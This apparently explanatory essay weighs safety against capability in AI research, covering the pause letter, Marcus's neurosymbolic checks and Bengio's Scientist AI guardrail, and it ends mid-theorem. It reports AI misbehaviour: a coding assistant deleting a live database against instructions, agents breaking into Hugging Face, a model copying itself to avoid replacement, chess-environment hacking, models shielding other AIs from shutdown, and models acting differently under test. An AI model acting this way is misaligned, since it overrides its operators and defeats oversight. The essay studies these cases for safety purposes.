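# Should AI research aim at safety and trustworthiness before greater capability?

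## What the dispute is about

Organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI) divide their effort between capability research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or faster, and safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes testing, monitoring, safeguards and alignment, which means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Some researchers, officials and company leaders think the balance is wrong and want more work on systems that people can rely on and less on raw capability, especially capability gained by building ever larger versions of the same sort of system. Their opponents answer that the benefits come from capability, that engineers learn safety by building things, and that rivals will not wait. The argument is more than twenty years old, and in 2026 the heads of several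 leading AI companies moved closer to the critics' position.

### How developers make a language model

Most current general-purpose AI has at its core a language model, a system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes how developers build these models.

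Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. The network predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By the end, the weights hold a broad store of facts and patterns that nobody wrote in by hand or can simply read off.

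Post-training then makes the raw model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, such as working code or correct arithmetic. These methods don't reward truth in general. Pre-training favours likely text, ratings favour text that people like, and automatic checks favour correct answers only where a checker exists. Finally, developers connect the model to other software. With a web browser, a memory and permission to act, it becomes an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction.

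Scaling means improving models mainly by using more data, parameters and compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI) in the same basic design. Most of the past decade's gains came from larger training runs. Since early 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so "scaling" in today's arguments often includes these methods too. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

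### What capability leaves out

The same report gives an example of a fluent but untrustworthy answer. A riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. The answer is a coffee bean. One model answered "sugar cube" and justified this clue by clue, claiming for example that sugar is white but looks dark in coffee and that people keep it on high shelves. It ended by remarking how well everything fitted. The answer read like a good explanation, and nothing in its tone marked it as a guess. A second model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, considered pencils and candles and then arrived at the coffee bean. Greater capability fixed this error, but whether it fixes such errors in general is one of the main points on which the two sides disagree.

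A system is truthful if what it says is true. It is honest if it says what it holds to be true, so an honest system can still be wrong. A hallucination, such as the sugar cube example, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A well-calibrated model would still make mistakes, but its stated confidence would match its accuracy, so 80% of the claims it gave 80% confidence would be right.

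Reliability means doing a task correctly and consistently, including on repeated runs and when conditions change slightly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw their account of it from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it withstands small disturbances, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

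Their consistency measure shows how far reliability and capability can come apart. Run an agent on one task many times, call the fraction of successes $p$, and score the task $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, and so does an agent that always fails; an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. An upgrade that takes an agent from never managing a task to managing it every other time is plainly a gain in capability, and it drops the consistency score from 1 to 0. (The published score is an average over many tasks, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

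Controllability is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a system. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant was capable of operating the database, but the instructions didn't stop it from deleting the data, and there was no effective guardrail, meaning a mechanism that checks or limits what an AI system says or does. In this debate, trustworthiness means the combination of truthfulness, reliability, security and controllability that would justify relying on a system.

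### Three claims that people run together

Someone who wants AI research to "put safety first" may mean that safety should get a larger share of the effort, that capability should grow more slowly, or that the dominant technical approach, scaling up language models, should be replaced by a different one. People often hold these views together, but none of them implies the others.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research, calls for safety to get a larger share of AI research. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its stated purpose is to drive investment so that safety research keeps pace with capability (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It does not make slower development or a new kind of model a condition. One of its arguments should appeal even to people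 who want AI to advance quickly: doubts about whether agents are reliable and secure are holding back adoption, so safety research would help AI spread.

A person can also want the technology to grow more slowly without wanting to give it up, as some people who build language models do. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government for a slower pace in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace in September. The usual reason for slowing down is to gain time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which a harmful technology can become safe as people find remedies, but this happens more slowly the more widely the technology is already used. Going slowly then helps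 in two ways, because people learn whether the technology is harmful while its use is still small, and they have longer to fix it. This reasoning does not depend on the technology's internal design.

Yann LeCun has the opposite combination of views. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. He regards large language models as a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), and founded AMI Labs to build "world models" instead, systems meant to learn how the world behaves. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he was not worried about recent incidents in which AI agents got out of control, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He blamed leaky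 test environments and called the company leaders' warnings destructive. If his alternative design works, capability would presumably grow faster.

Doing more safety research and slowing capability research are separate proposals, though they affect each other in practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so moving many of them to safety work would slow capability research for a while. But a company can hire more safety staff while expanding capability research even faster, and a government could cap compute without funding any safety research.

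### From Bostrom's proposal to the 2023 open letter

The policy idea behind much of this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, he started from the difficulty of banning a technology. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but with something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach could destroy humanity.

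People can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Under this approach, vaccines and sensors would come before biological weapons, and defences against tiny destructive machines would come before the machines.

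Somewhat surprisingly, Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later anyway, and that getting it early would help with all the other dangers. So the principle does not settle the present dispute by itself, because how it applies depends on whether advanced AI is considered a protective technology or a dangerous one.

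Later writers mostly discussed this policy as a response to danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a version that delays advanced AI and other risky technologies while funding research on AI safety and biosafety. It also argues that the delay should have a limit. If each year of alignment research achieves less than the last, the yearly reduction in risk from AI will eventually be smaller than the risk that another dangerous technology appears that year. Waiting longer would then increase the overall risk, so a delay of centuries would be a mistake even for someone who mainly fears AI.

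The idea of slowing frontier AI development reached a wide public with the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It also called for research and development to refocus on making existing leading systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal".

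That wording combines a temporary slowdown with a shift of effort. It calls for improving "today's" systems rather than abandoning language models. The letter comes closest to criticising their design when it objects to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", and it gives no figure for how much of the effort should go to safety. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would bind only a handful of developers, would not affect products already on the market, and could be defined by a limit on training compute. It also says that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. That claim would be harder to defend now, because the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, puts freely downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

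No pause followed. Aguirre (2024), the institute's director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up. He also listed a year of government activity: a US executive order on sharing safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at the Bletchley summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, and the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with helping to make it normal to voice deep fears about AI, which is a more modest and more plausible claim. It also reports the investor Reid Hoffman's complaint that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. By 2025 the institute was asking for more, a prohibition on developing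 superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that it could be done safely. That statement has drawn about 134,000 signatures, compared with about 32,000 for the 2023 letter.

For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories of the letter and heard from 37. The respondents shared a belief that AI was moving too fast, but almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that people with very different opinions signed the letter. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, the scientist Gary Marcus explained that he had endorsed it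 for its emphasis on trustworthy and reliable systems, which he thought current approaches were not delivering.

### Where things stand in December 2026

AI systems are now far stronger than GPT-4. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In February, Bengio and colleagues had still listed mathematics that needs novel insight among the things AI could not do. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers within a day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. There is no version for people to read. Alpöge's attempt at one passed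 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In computer security, the Singapore Consensus reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Agents also increasingly act on live systems with little supervision. Mathematicians can rely on the Riemann proof because separate programs checked it, but no such checker exists for most of what people ask AI to do.

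There are four positions on what to do next. Some researchers hold that scaled-up language models will never be trustworthy enough and that the money should go into other designs. Others, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want to build AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. A third group would keep the present technology but spend much more on safety research and slow the growth of capability until safety catches up. Those who put capability first reply that stronger systems bring the benefits, that developers learn how to make such systems safe by building them, and that a country which slows down loses its lead to a rival.

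## The case for replacing the dominant approach

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that language models are the wrong foundation for AI that people can trust. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) went further and called for a public boycott. He fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens, wars that AI-written disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, because he thinks people are too spread out and too resilient. In his view, the danger arises because companies are giving more and more power to machines that are too unreliable to trust, not because the machines are too intelligent.

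Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models choose their words by probability.
2. They are often right and sometimes badly wrong, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be.
3. Bigger models still make these errors.
4. Almost all the money in AI nevertheless follows this one approach.
5. So researchers should turn to systems that follow instructions reliably and consistently, and companies should stop building the current kind, or at least stop deploying it, until it can be trusted.

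Marcus leaves a way out. If the companies made language models reliable he would drop his objection, but he doesn't think they know how.

Language models are called probabilistic because at each step they assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. This randomness is easy to remove. If the software always picks the most likely piece, the output becomes repeatable, or nearly so. But a model whose most likely answer to the coffee bean riddle is "sugar cube" will then give that answer every time. Marcus asks for determinism, but he needs a system whose behaviour people can work out in advance from its rules.

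His examples of dependable AI are search engines, recommendation engines and route planners, none of which, he says, ever hacked a website on its own. This point is weaker than it looks, because a route planner can only return a route, and many recommendation engines learn statistically from data, much as language models do. The good record of these systems may be due as much to their narrow tasks as to their design.

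Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, supports the claim that errors survive scaling with the example of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that had 15 times the compute of its predecessor. The model gave Marcus a completely confident account of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. These anecdotes show that errors survived one large increase in compute, but finding out how often errors occur and whether they are becoming rarer requires systematic measurement of hallucination and reliability. In November 2026 Marcus, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, still found the systems poor at following instructions. He accepted that there was a case that they were improving, but doubted that the improvement was fast enough to justify the investment.

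His 2025 essay put total spending at about half a trillion dollars, with a similar sum planned for Stargate, a data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. He described American and Chinese companies as taking essentially the same approach. The figures are round and include buildings and chips as well as research, but the general picture seems right.

### A model that proposes and a program that checks

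The alternative people most associate with Marcus is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logical relations, such as if–then statements, algebra and computer code. It led the field for decades until neural networks overtook it in the early 2010s, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Neural networks handle messy material like ordinary language well, but their output includes fabrications. Symbolic programs follow their rules transparently, but somebody has to supply the rules, and searching through them can take a very long time.

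Learned models and symbolic programs can be combined in many ways. The one that matters most for trust has the model propose an answer and the program check it. Suppose a hospital manager asks for a rota in which Ana, Ben and Cho each work one night from Monday to Wednesday. Ana can't work on Monday, and Ben takes over from Cho, so he must work the night after her.

First, the language model turns the request into rules that a program can test. Each name appears exactly once, Ana's night is not Monday, and Ben's night is Cho's night plus one. Next, the model proposes a rota, such as Ana, Cho, Ben. The checker finds Ana on Monday, rejects the rota and reports which rule it broke. The model then tries Cho, Ben, Ana. This rota passes, and it is the first one the manager sees.

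If the checker works correctly, every rota it accepts obeys the recorded rules, no matter how the model produced it or whether the model would have produced a different one on another day. According to a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), sound formal reasoning guarantees a conclusion if the starting knowledge is right, while the reasoning of language models is only plausible. Engineers already rely on formal methods to verify chips, software and communication protocols.

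A symbolic program can also prove that no answer exists. Say Ben has an exam on Wednesday morning and wants Tuesday night off. The program can try all six possible orders and report that none works. A language model might also say that none works, but that wouldn't prove it.

But the guarantee covers only the rules as written. If the model leaves out Ben's exam when it translates the request, the checker will approve a rota that has him working the night before it. Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of a long-running project to write common sense down as logic, ran into this problem when they asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about somebody touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. According to Scientific American, the translation looked right at first, but on closer reading it had the date touching the object. Current models are far better at writing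 formal languages, but a person or another fallible system must still judge whether the formal version means what the user meant.

The same gap appears at the top of mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It also released a version in the proof-checking language Lean, as Cook (2026) noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* Lean could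 be used to confirm the theorem OpenAI had written down, but not to determine whether it was the theorem mathematicians cared about. Checking a proof doesn't bring understanding either. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed OpenAI's 166-page manuscript to be correct but had learned very little from it.

For many everyday tasks, the best available check is partial. A program could compare the Billings earthquake with a seismic catalogue and reject it, and AAAI mentions calculators and citation indexes as similar tools. These checks are only as reliable as their data, and a system that searches the open web can pick up errors and even satire.

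For other tasks, nobody has a formal check. No program can prove that a biography is fair, that a summary kept what mattered, or that an email won't hurt a colleague. Writing more rules doesn't simply solve this problem, as Lenat's project, Cyc, shows. Cyc began in 1984 and now holds more than 25 million statements, but even a useful rule like "People love their children" has plenty of exceptions. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who favours symbolic methods where they help, told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

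Agents fall somewhere in between. Database permissions could have stopped the Replit assistant from deleting live data, whatever commands it issued. But somebody has to think of the forbidden action beforehand, and an agent with a browser and an email account can do harm in ways nobody anticipated.

Some leading researchers oppose combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award announced in 2025, argued in a 2019 essay that hand-built knowledge has repeatedly lost to general methods that learn and search with more computing power. He told Scientific American that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn. But there are good counterexamples. Stockfish, the best chess program, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal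 moves. Jiayuan Mao, who worked with Kaelbling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, taught a system to answer questions about how objects, such as coloured blocks, relate to each other. By her account, a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, and adding a symbolic part cut this to a tenth. Both tasks have tidy rules, though, and Sutton's argument is strongest for tasks that don't.

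### Why fund more than one approach

A person can reject most of what Marcus says about language models and still want to fund alternatives. If nobody knows which design will turn out to be trustworthy, funding several raises the chance that at least one will.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that language models have a 70% chance of ever becoming trustworthy and a rival design has a 15% chance, and that the success of one tells us nothing about the other. Funding both gives a chance of

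$$1 - (0.30 \times 0.85) = 74.5\%$$

that at least one succeeds. The rival's money has to come from somewhere, and taking it from language models might lower their chances. But the trade is still worthwhile as long as their chance stays above about 65%. For an approach that has already absorbed hundreds of billions of dollars, losing a few per cent of its budget would probably cost much less than five percentage points.

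History gives this argument some support. Researchers hailed each of AI's earlier paradigms in turn, according to *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a report from the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that helps set directions for computer science. Some of those paradigms, such as symbolic AI, disappointed, so the same history is a reason to doubt any favoured approach, including Marcus's.

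The calculation depends on the two designs failing for different reasons. If language models fail because nobody can write down precisely what counts as harm, a symbolic checker will fail for the same reason and the second bet adds nothing. Neurosymbolic systems are also only a partial alternative, since most of them contain a neural network, often a language model. LeCun's world models and Bengio's proposal for an honest predictor without goals might spread the risk better. Someone as sceptical as Sutton would put the chance of a symbolic rival succeeding well below 15%.

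Marcus also makes an economic argument. He warned in 2023 that companies using similar techniques and data would face price wars and thin profits. By November 2026 he thought he had been right, though he conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. The share price falls he describes, such as 29% for the chip maker Nvidia over six months, may mean that investors overpaid, but they are poor evidence about whether engineers can make language models reliable.

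The diversity argument gives governments and foundations a reason to fund neglected designs, but no reason to stop work on the leading one.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Sceptics of scaling often cite the survey that accompanied AAAI's March 2025 report. Of its 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that reasons and applies its knowledge to new situations as well as people do. Van der Weij reported in a post on the results that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

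People often read too much into this striking result. The question was about AGI, which is neither necessary for reliability nor a guarantee of it. It was also about scaling up current approaches, so a researcher who expected a new kind of neural network to succeed could also have answered "unlikely". Scientific American nevertheless described respondents as denying that neural networks alone would be enough. The 76% also may not be a share of all 475 respondents, since they chose which topics to answer. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

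The answers on symbolic AI are closer to Marcus's case. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important. But only 37.4% thought a process must guarantee correctness to count as reasoning. AAAI suggested that researchers needed to hear more about the successes of formal methods.

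Van der Weij notes that 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose the reverse. Someone could hold the majority view and still expect scaling to work.

The survey is now old as a forecast because respondents answered before nearly all the gains of 2025 and 2026. Their reasons for doubt were mostly limits in ability, including weak long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

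### Forecasts of a wall, and what happened next

Marcus published an essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, counts two more waves of such forecasts. The first came in late 2024, when reports emerged that larger models were bringing diminishing returns, and the second came in 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed people. Capabilities kept rising each time. Lovely argues that any single technique improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and that researchers move on to the next technique before overall progress levels off. For instance, the "wall" of 2024 coincided with the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

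The clearest numbers come from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the top tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The Navier–Stokes proof came in the same month, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months later. Anyone who took "hitting a wall" to mean that language models would soon stop improving much was wrong.

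Marcus's more careful wording has held up better. In 2025 he wrote that "pure scaling", meaning adding data and chips, had failed, and Lovely's account of one technique taking over from another partly agrees. But Marcus also expected the next technique, letting models compute for longer before they answer, to help for a while on problems such as mathematics and code, where companies can generate plenty of verified examples. He thought it probably wouldn't be enough to rescue generative AI. He was right about where the gains would come but seems to have badly underestimated their size.

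To his credit, he has also made forecasts that other people can check. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on a set of tasks that he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three of them. One task, as worded in The Next Web (2022), was to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can verify. Supporters raised the stake to $500,000, and Musk never replied, according to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022). In December 2024 Marcus agreed a second bet, on ten tasks, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027 (Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*).

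Marcus seems most likely to lose on the proof task, which is in both bets. Helping to produce the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is arguably harder than translating an ordinary published proof, though the second bet still requires success on 20 papers out of 20. Several of the other tasks test reliability as much as ability. They require legal briefs without a single invented case, biographies without obvious hallucinations, and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, "reliably". A very capable model could fail all of these through occasional mistakes.

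Marcus argues that the famous mathematical proofs are successes for roughly the approach he recommended, since they came from a learned model working with Lean, a symbolic checker. When OpenAI released a large batch of further results in October, Marcus (2026) said in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that they might be a step towards AGI, or might only be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where results can be checked. OpenAI had not disclosed enough for anyone to tell which explanation was right.

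This reply successfully defends part of his argument, because making the model larger would never give the assurance that a proof checker gives. But proof checkers existed long before 2025, and the main change in the following year and a half was to the model making the proposals. FrontierMath also counts against the reply, because its scoring compares a model's final answer with the correct one and doesn't require a Lean proof. The evidence favours adding symbolic checkers to strong language models, and gives little support to starting again without those models.

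Marcus also complained that OpenAI had not given the system's failure rate, which matters a great deal outside mathematics. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts will produce at least one valid proof with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%, and Lean will discard the rest. The combined system is dependable although the model is wrong 99% of the time. Someone who asks a language model whether to sign a contract usually gets only one answer and has no equivalent of Lean to reject it if it is wrong.

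## The case for AI that predicts honestly and has no goals

When no program can check the answer to a question, the next best thing to a proof would be a probability that people could trust. Marcus asks for systems that follow rules predictably. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals for what people do with the estimate. He calls it Scientist AI, and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for making honesty the target of training.

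### How training could produce unwanted goals

Bengio argues that both stages of training can give a model unintended goals. In pre-training, a model learns to reproduce what people write, and people want to survive, win arguments and protect their friends. A model that imitates them well may pick up behaviour that serves those wants. In post-training, developers reward answers that raters like, and raters can like flattery as much as truth. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the result "implicit agency" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in the system's answers. They also give an older argument that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so training a system hard towards one outcome may also teach it to resist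 being shut down.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio cites one model that learned it was about to be replaced and copied its code to where the new version would run, and another that hacked the computer when it was losing at chess. Most such cases come from tests, so a sceptic can say that the model was playing a role the test had suggested. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, accepted this but pointed out that a model playing a role could still do real damage.

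Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on imitation, since companies deliberately train agents to pursue goals. Bengio worries about both. He pointed to models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It is hard to see how rewards would teach that, but models could have learned it by imitating people, who protect others like themselves. He thinks companies have to keep finding and fixing misbehaviour in their own models, and that this gets harder as models learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them. He doesn't claim that the companies' present methods must fail.

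### Separating "someone said X" from "X is true"

Scientist AI would keep today's neural networks and most of the same raw text. It would change how developers present the text and what they train the network to do with it.

Software first puts every record into one of two forms. It turns most text into a statement that somebody said something, with the source and date attached. A claim on a flat-Earth website becomes "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward", which is true whether or not the Earth is. The software enters direct measurements, proven theorems and program outputs as plain facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers can decide this source by source, so nobody has to judge each statement.

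The network, which the paper calls the Predictor, then learns to explain the records. Whenever a record has somebody claiming X, a component called the Explainer must offer "X is true" as one possible reason, alongside others, such as that the speaker belongs to a group that believes X. The Predictor gives each of these hypotheses a probability. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting with a broad range of hypotheses, favouring simple ones, and reweighting them by how well they explain the data:

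$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context, $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records and $P_0$ holds the starting probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company announces that its new pill lowers blood pressure. Beforehand the chance that the pill works was 10%. The company would make the announcement with a probability of 95% if the pill worked and 60% if it didn't. The posterior is

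$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.60} \approx 15\%$$

The announcement barely changes the probability that the pill works, because the company would probably have made it either way. Then a trial finds that blood pressure fell, which had a 90% chance of happening if the pill works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The probability that the pill works rises to 76%. A model that only imitates text might repeat the company's claim because such claims are common.

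In this design, honesty means that the answer depends on the starting probabilities, the data and the limits of the network, and never on the effect the answer will have. When there is little evidence, an honest Predictor should give a probability well away from 0 and 1.

There are few verified facts about psychology or politics for a network to learn from. Bengio answers that theorems and program outputs mainly teach the network the form of a factual question, which it can then apply to other subjects. He agrees with Wiblin that current models probably represent truth internally, but thinks people lack a reliable way to ask for it, because a model trained on human text answers as some person would. Whether the factual form carries over from mathematics to politics is an open empirical question, and Wiblin could imagine it "completely falling apart". When an audience member asked which part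 of the programme might be hardest, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, named a related problem, that the hypotheses might gradually come to mean something different from their wording. He had arguments against this but couldn't rule it out.

### Training that ignores consequences

Researchers have long considered building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, but an oracle could acquire goals too. If developers reward it for the accuracy of its future forecasts, it can earn more reward by making the world easier to predict. Bengio gives the example that the world would be much easier to predict if humans killed each other. The oracle can also earn more reward by misleading people into giving it more computers.

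Scientist AI is meant to avoid this through consequence invariance, which means that training must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of past records. If a forecast changes the world, the change can enter the records for a later training run as an ordinary observation, but no Predictor is rewarded or penalised for causing it. Even picking the saved version that did best in real use would break the rule. The Predictor may still answer questions about consequences, since predicting an outcome does not require preferring it.

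Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Let $\sigma$ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. A Predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such $\sigma$. In their example, a value moves one step left or right along a number line at each moment, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Left and right are interchangeable, so the forecast at −4 has to be the mirror image of the forecast at +4. A Predictor that wanted to steer the value to +5 would have to push right from both places, so the rule excludes it. The rule does not exclude steering to 0, which looks the same in the mirror. The paper acknowledges this gap, and acknowledges that the property is hard to verify by watching a system's answers.

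Publishing a forecast can make it come true. If enough voters would back whichever candidate an AI predicted would win an election, either prediction would be correct, and the AI's choice between them would decide the result. In this design, the Predictor therefore estimates what would happen if a given forecast were published. If several forecasts would prove correct, separate code selects one using written criteria that people can audit.

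### The guardrail, with numbers

The same code, which the paper calls the scaffold, also runs the guardrail. Before it releases an answer or lets an agent act, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the action. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and blocks the action if it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold $\alpha$.

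Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the harm is losing data the company needs. The chance of that loss is 0.1% if the agent does nothing. The threshold is $\alpha = 1$, so the guardrail blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. All the numbers are invented.

| Proposed action | Predicted chance of harm | Increase in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
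| Delete old temporary files | 0.12% | 0.18 | Allowed |
| Delete a database table that looks unused | 5% | 3.96 | Blocked |
| Delete the same table, with a miscalibrated Predictor | 0.2% | 0.69 | Allowed |

If 5% is right, 1,000 deletions like this would lose needed data about 50 times. The miscalibrated Predictor would lead people to expect two losses, and the guardrail would let all 1,000 deletions through.

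How serious this is depends on where the 0.2% came from. If the records contained good evidence about such tables and the network didn't learn from it, more training should help, because training penalises any gap between the Predictor's estimate and the posterior. But if the records contained nothing relevant, 0.2% may be the posterior itself. In that case, more training on the same records would change nothing, and the company would still lose its data even though the Predictor was perfectly honest.

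Setting the threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio says society should make this choice. A low threshold also blocks harmless actions, which makes the system less useful.

### The safety bound

Honest mistakes like this one are outside the paper's guarantee. Its main theorem concerns a Predictor that goes wrong in a coordinated way, as a deceptive system would. Such a Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Training involves chance, since the network starts with random weights, so the theorem limits the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor. At every training step $t$,

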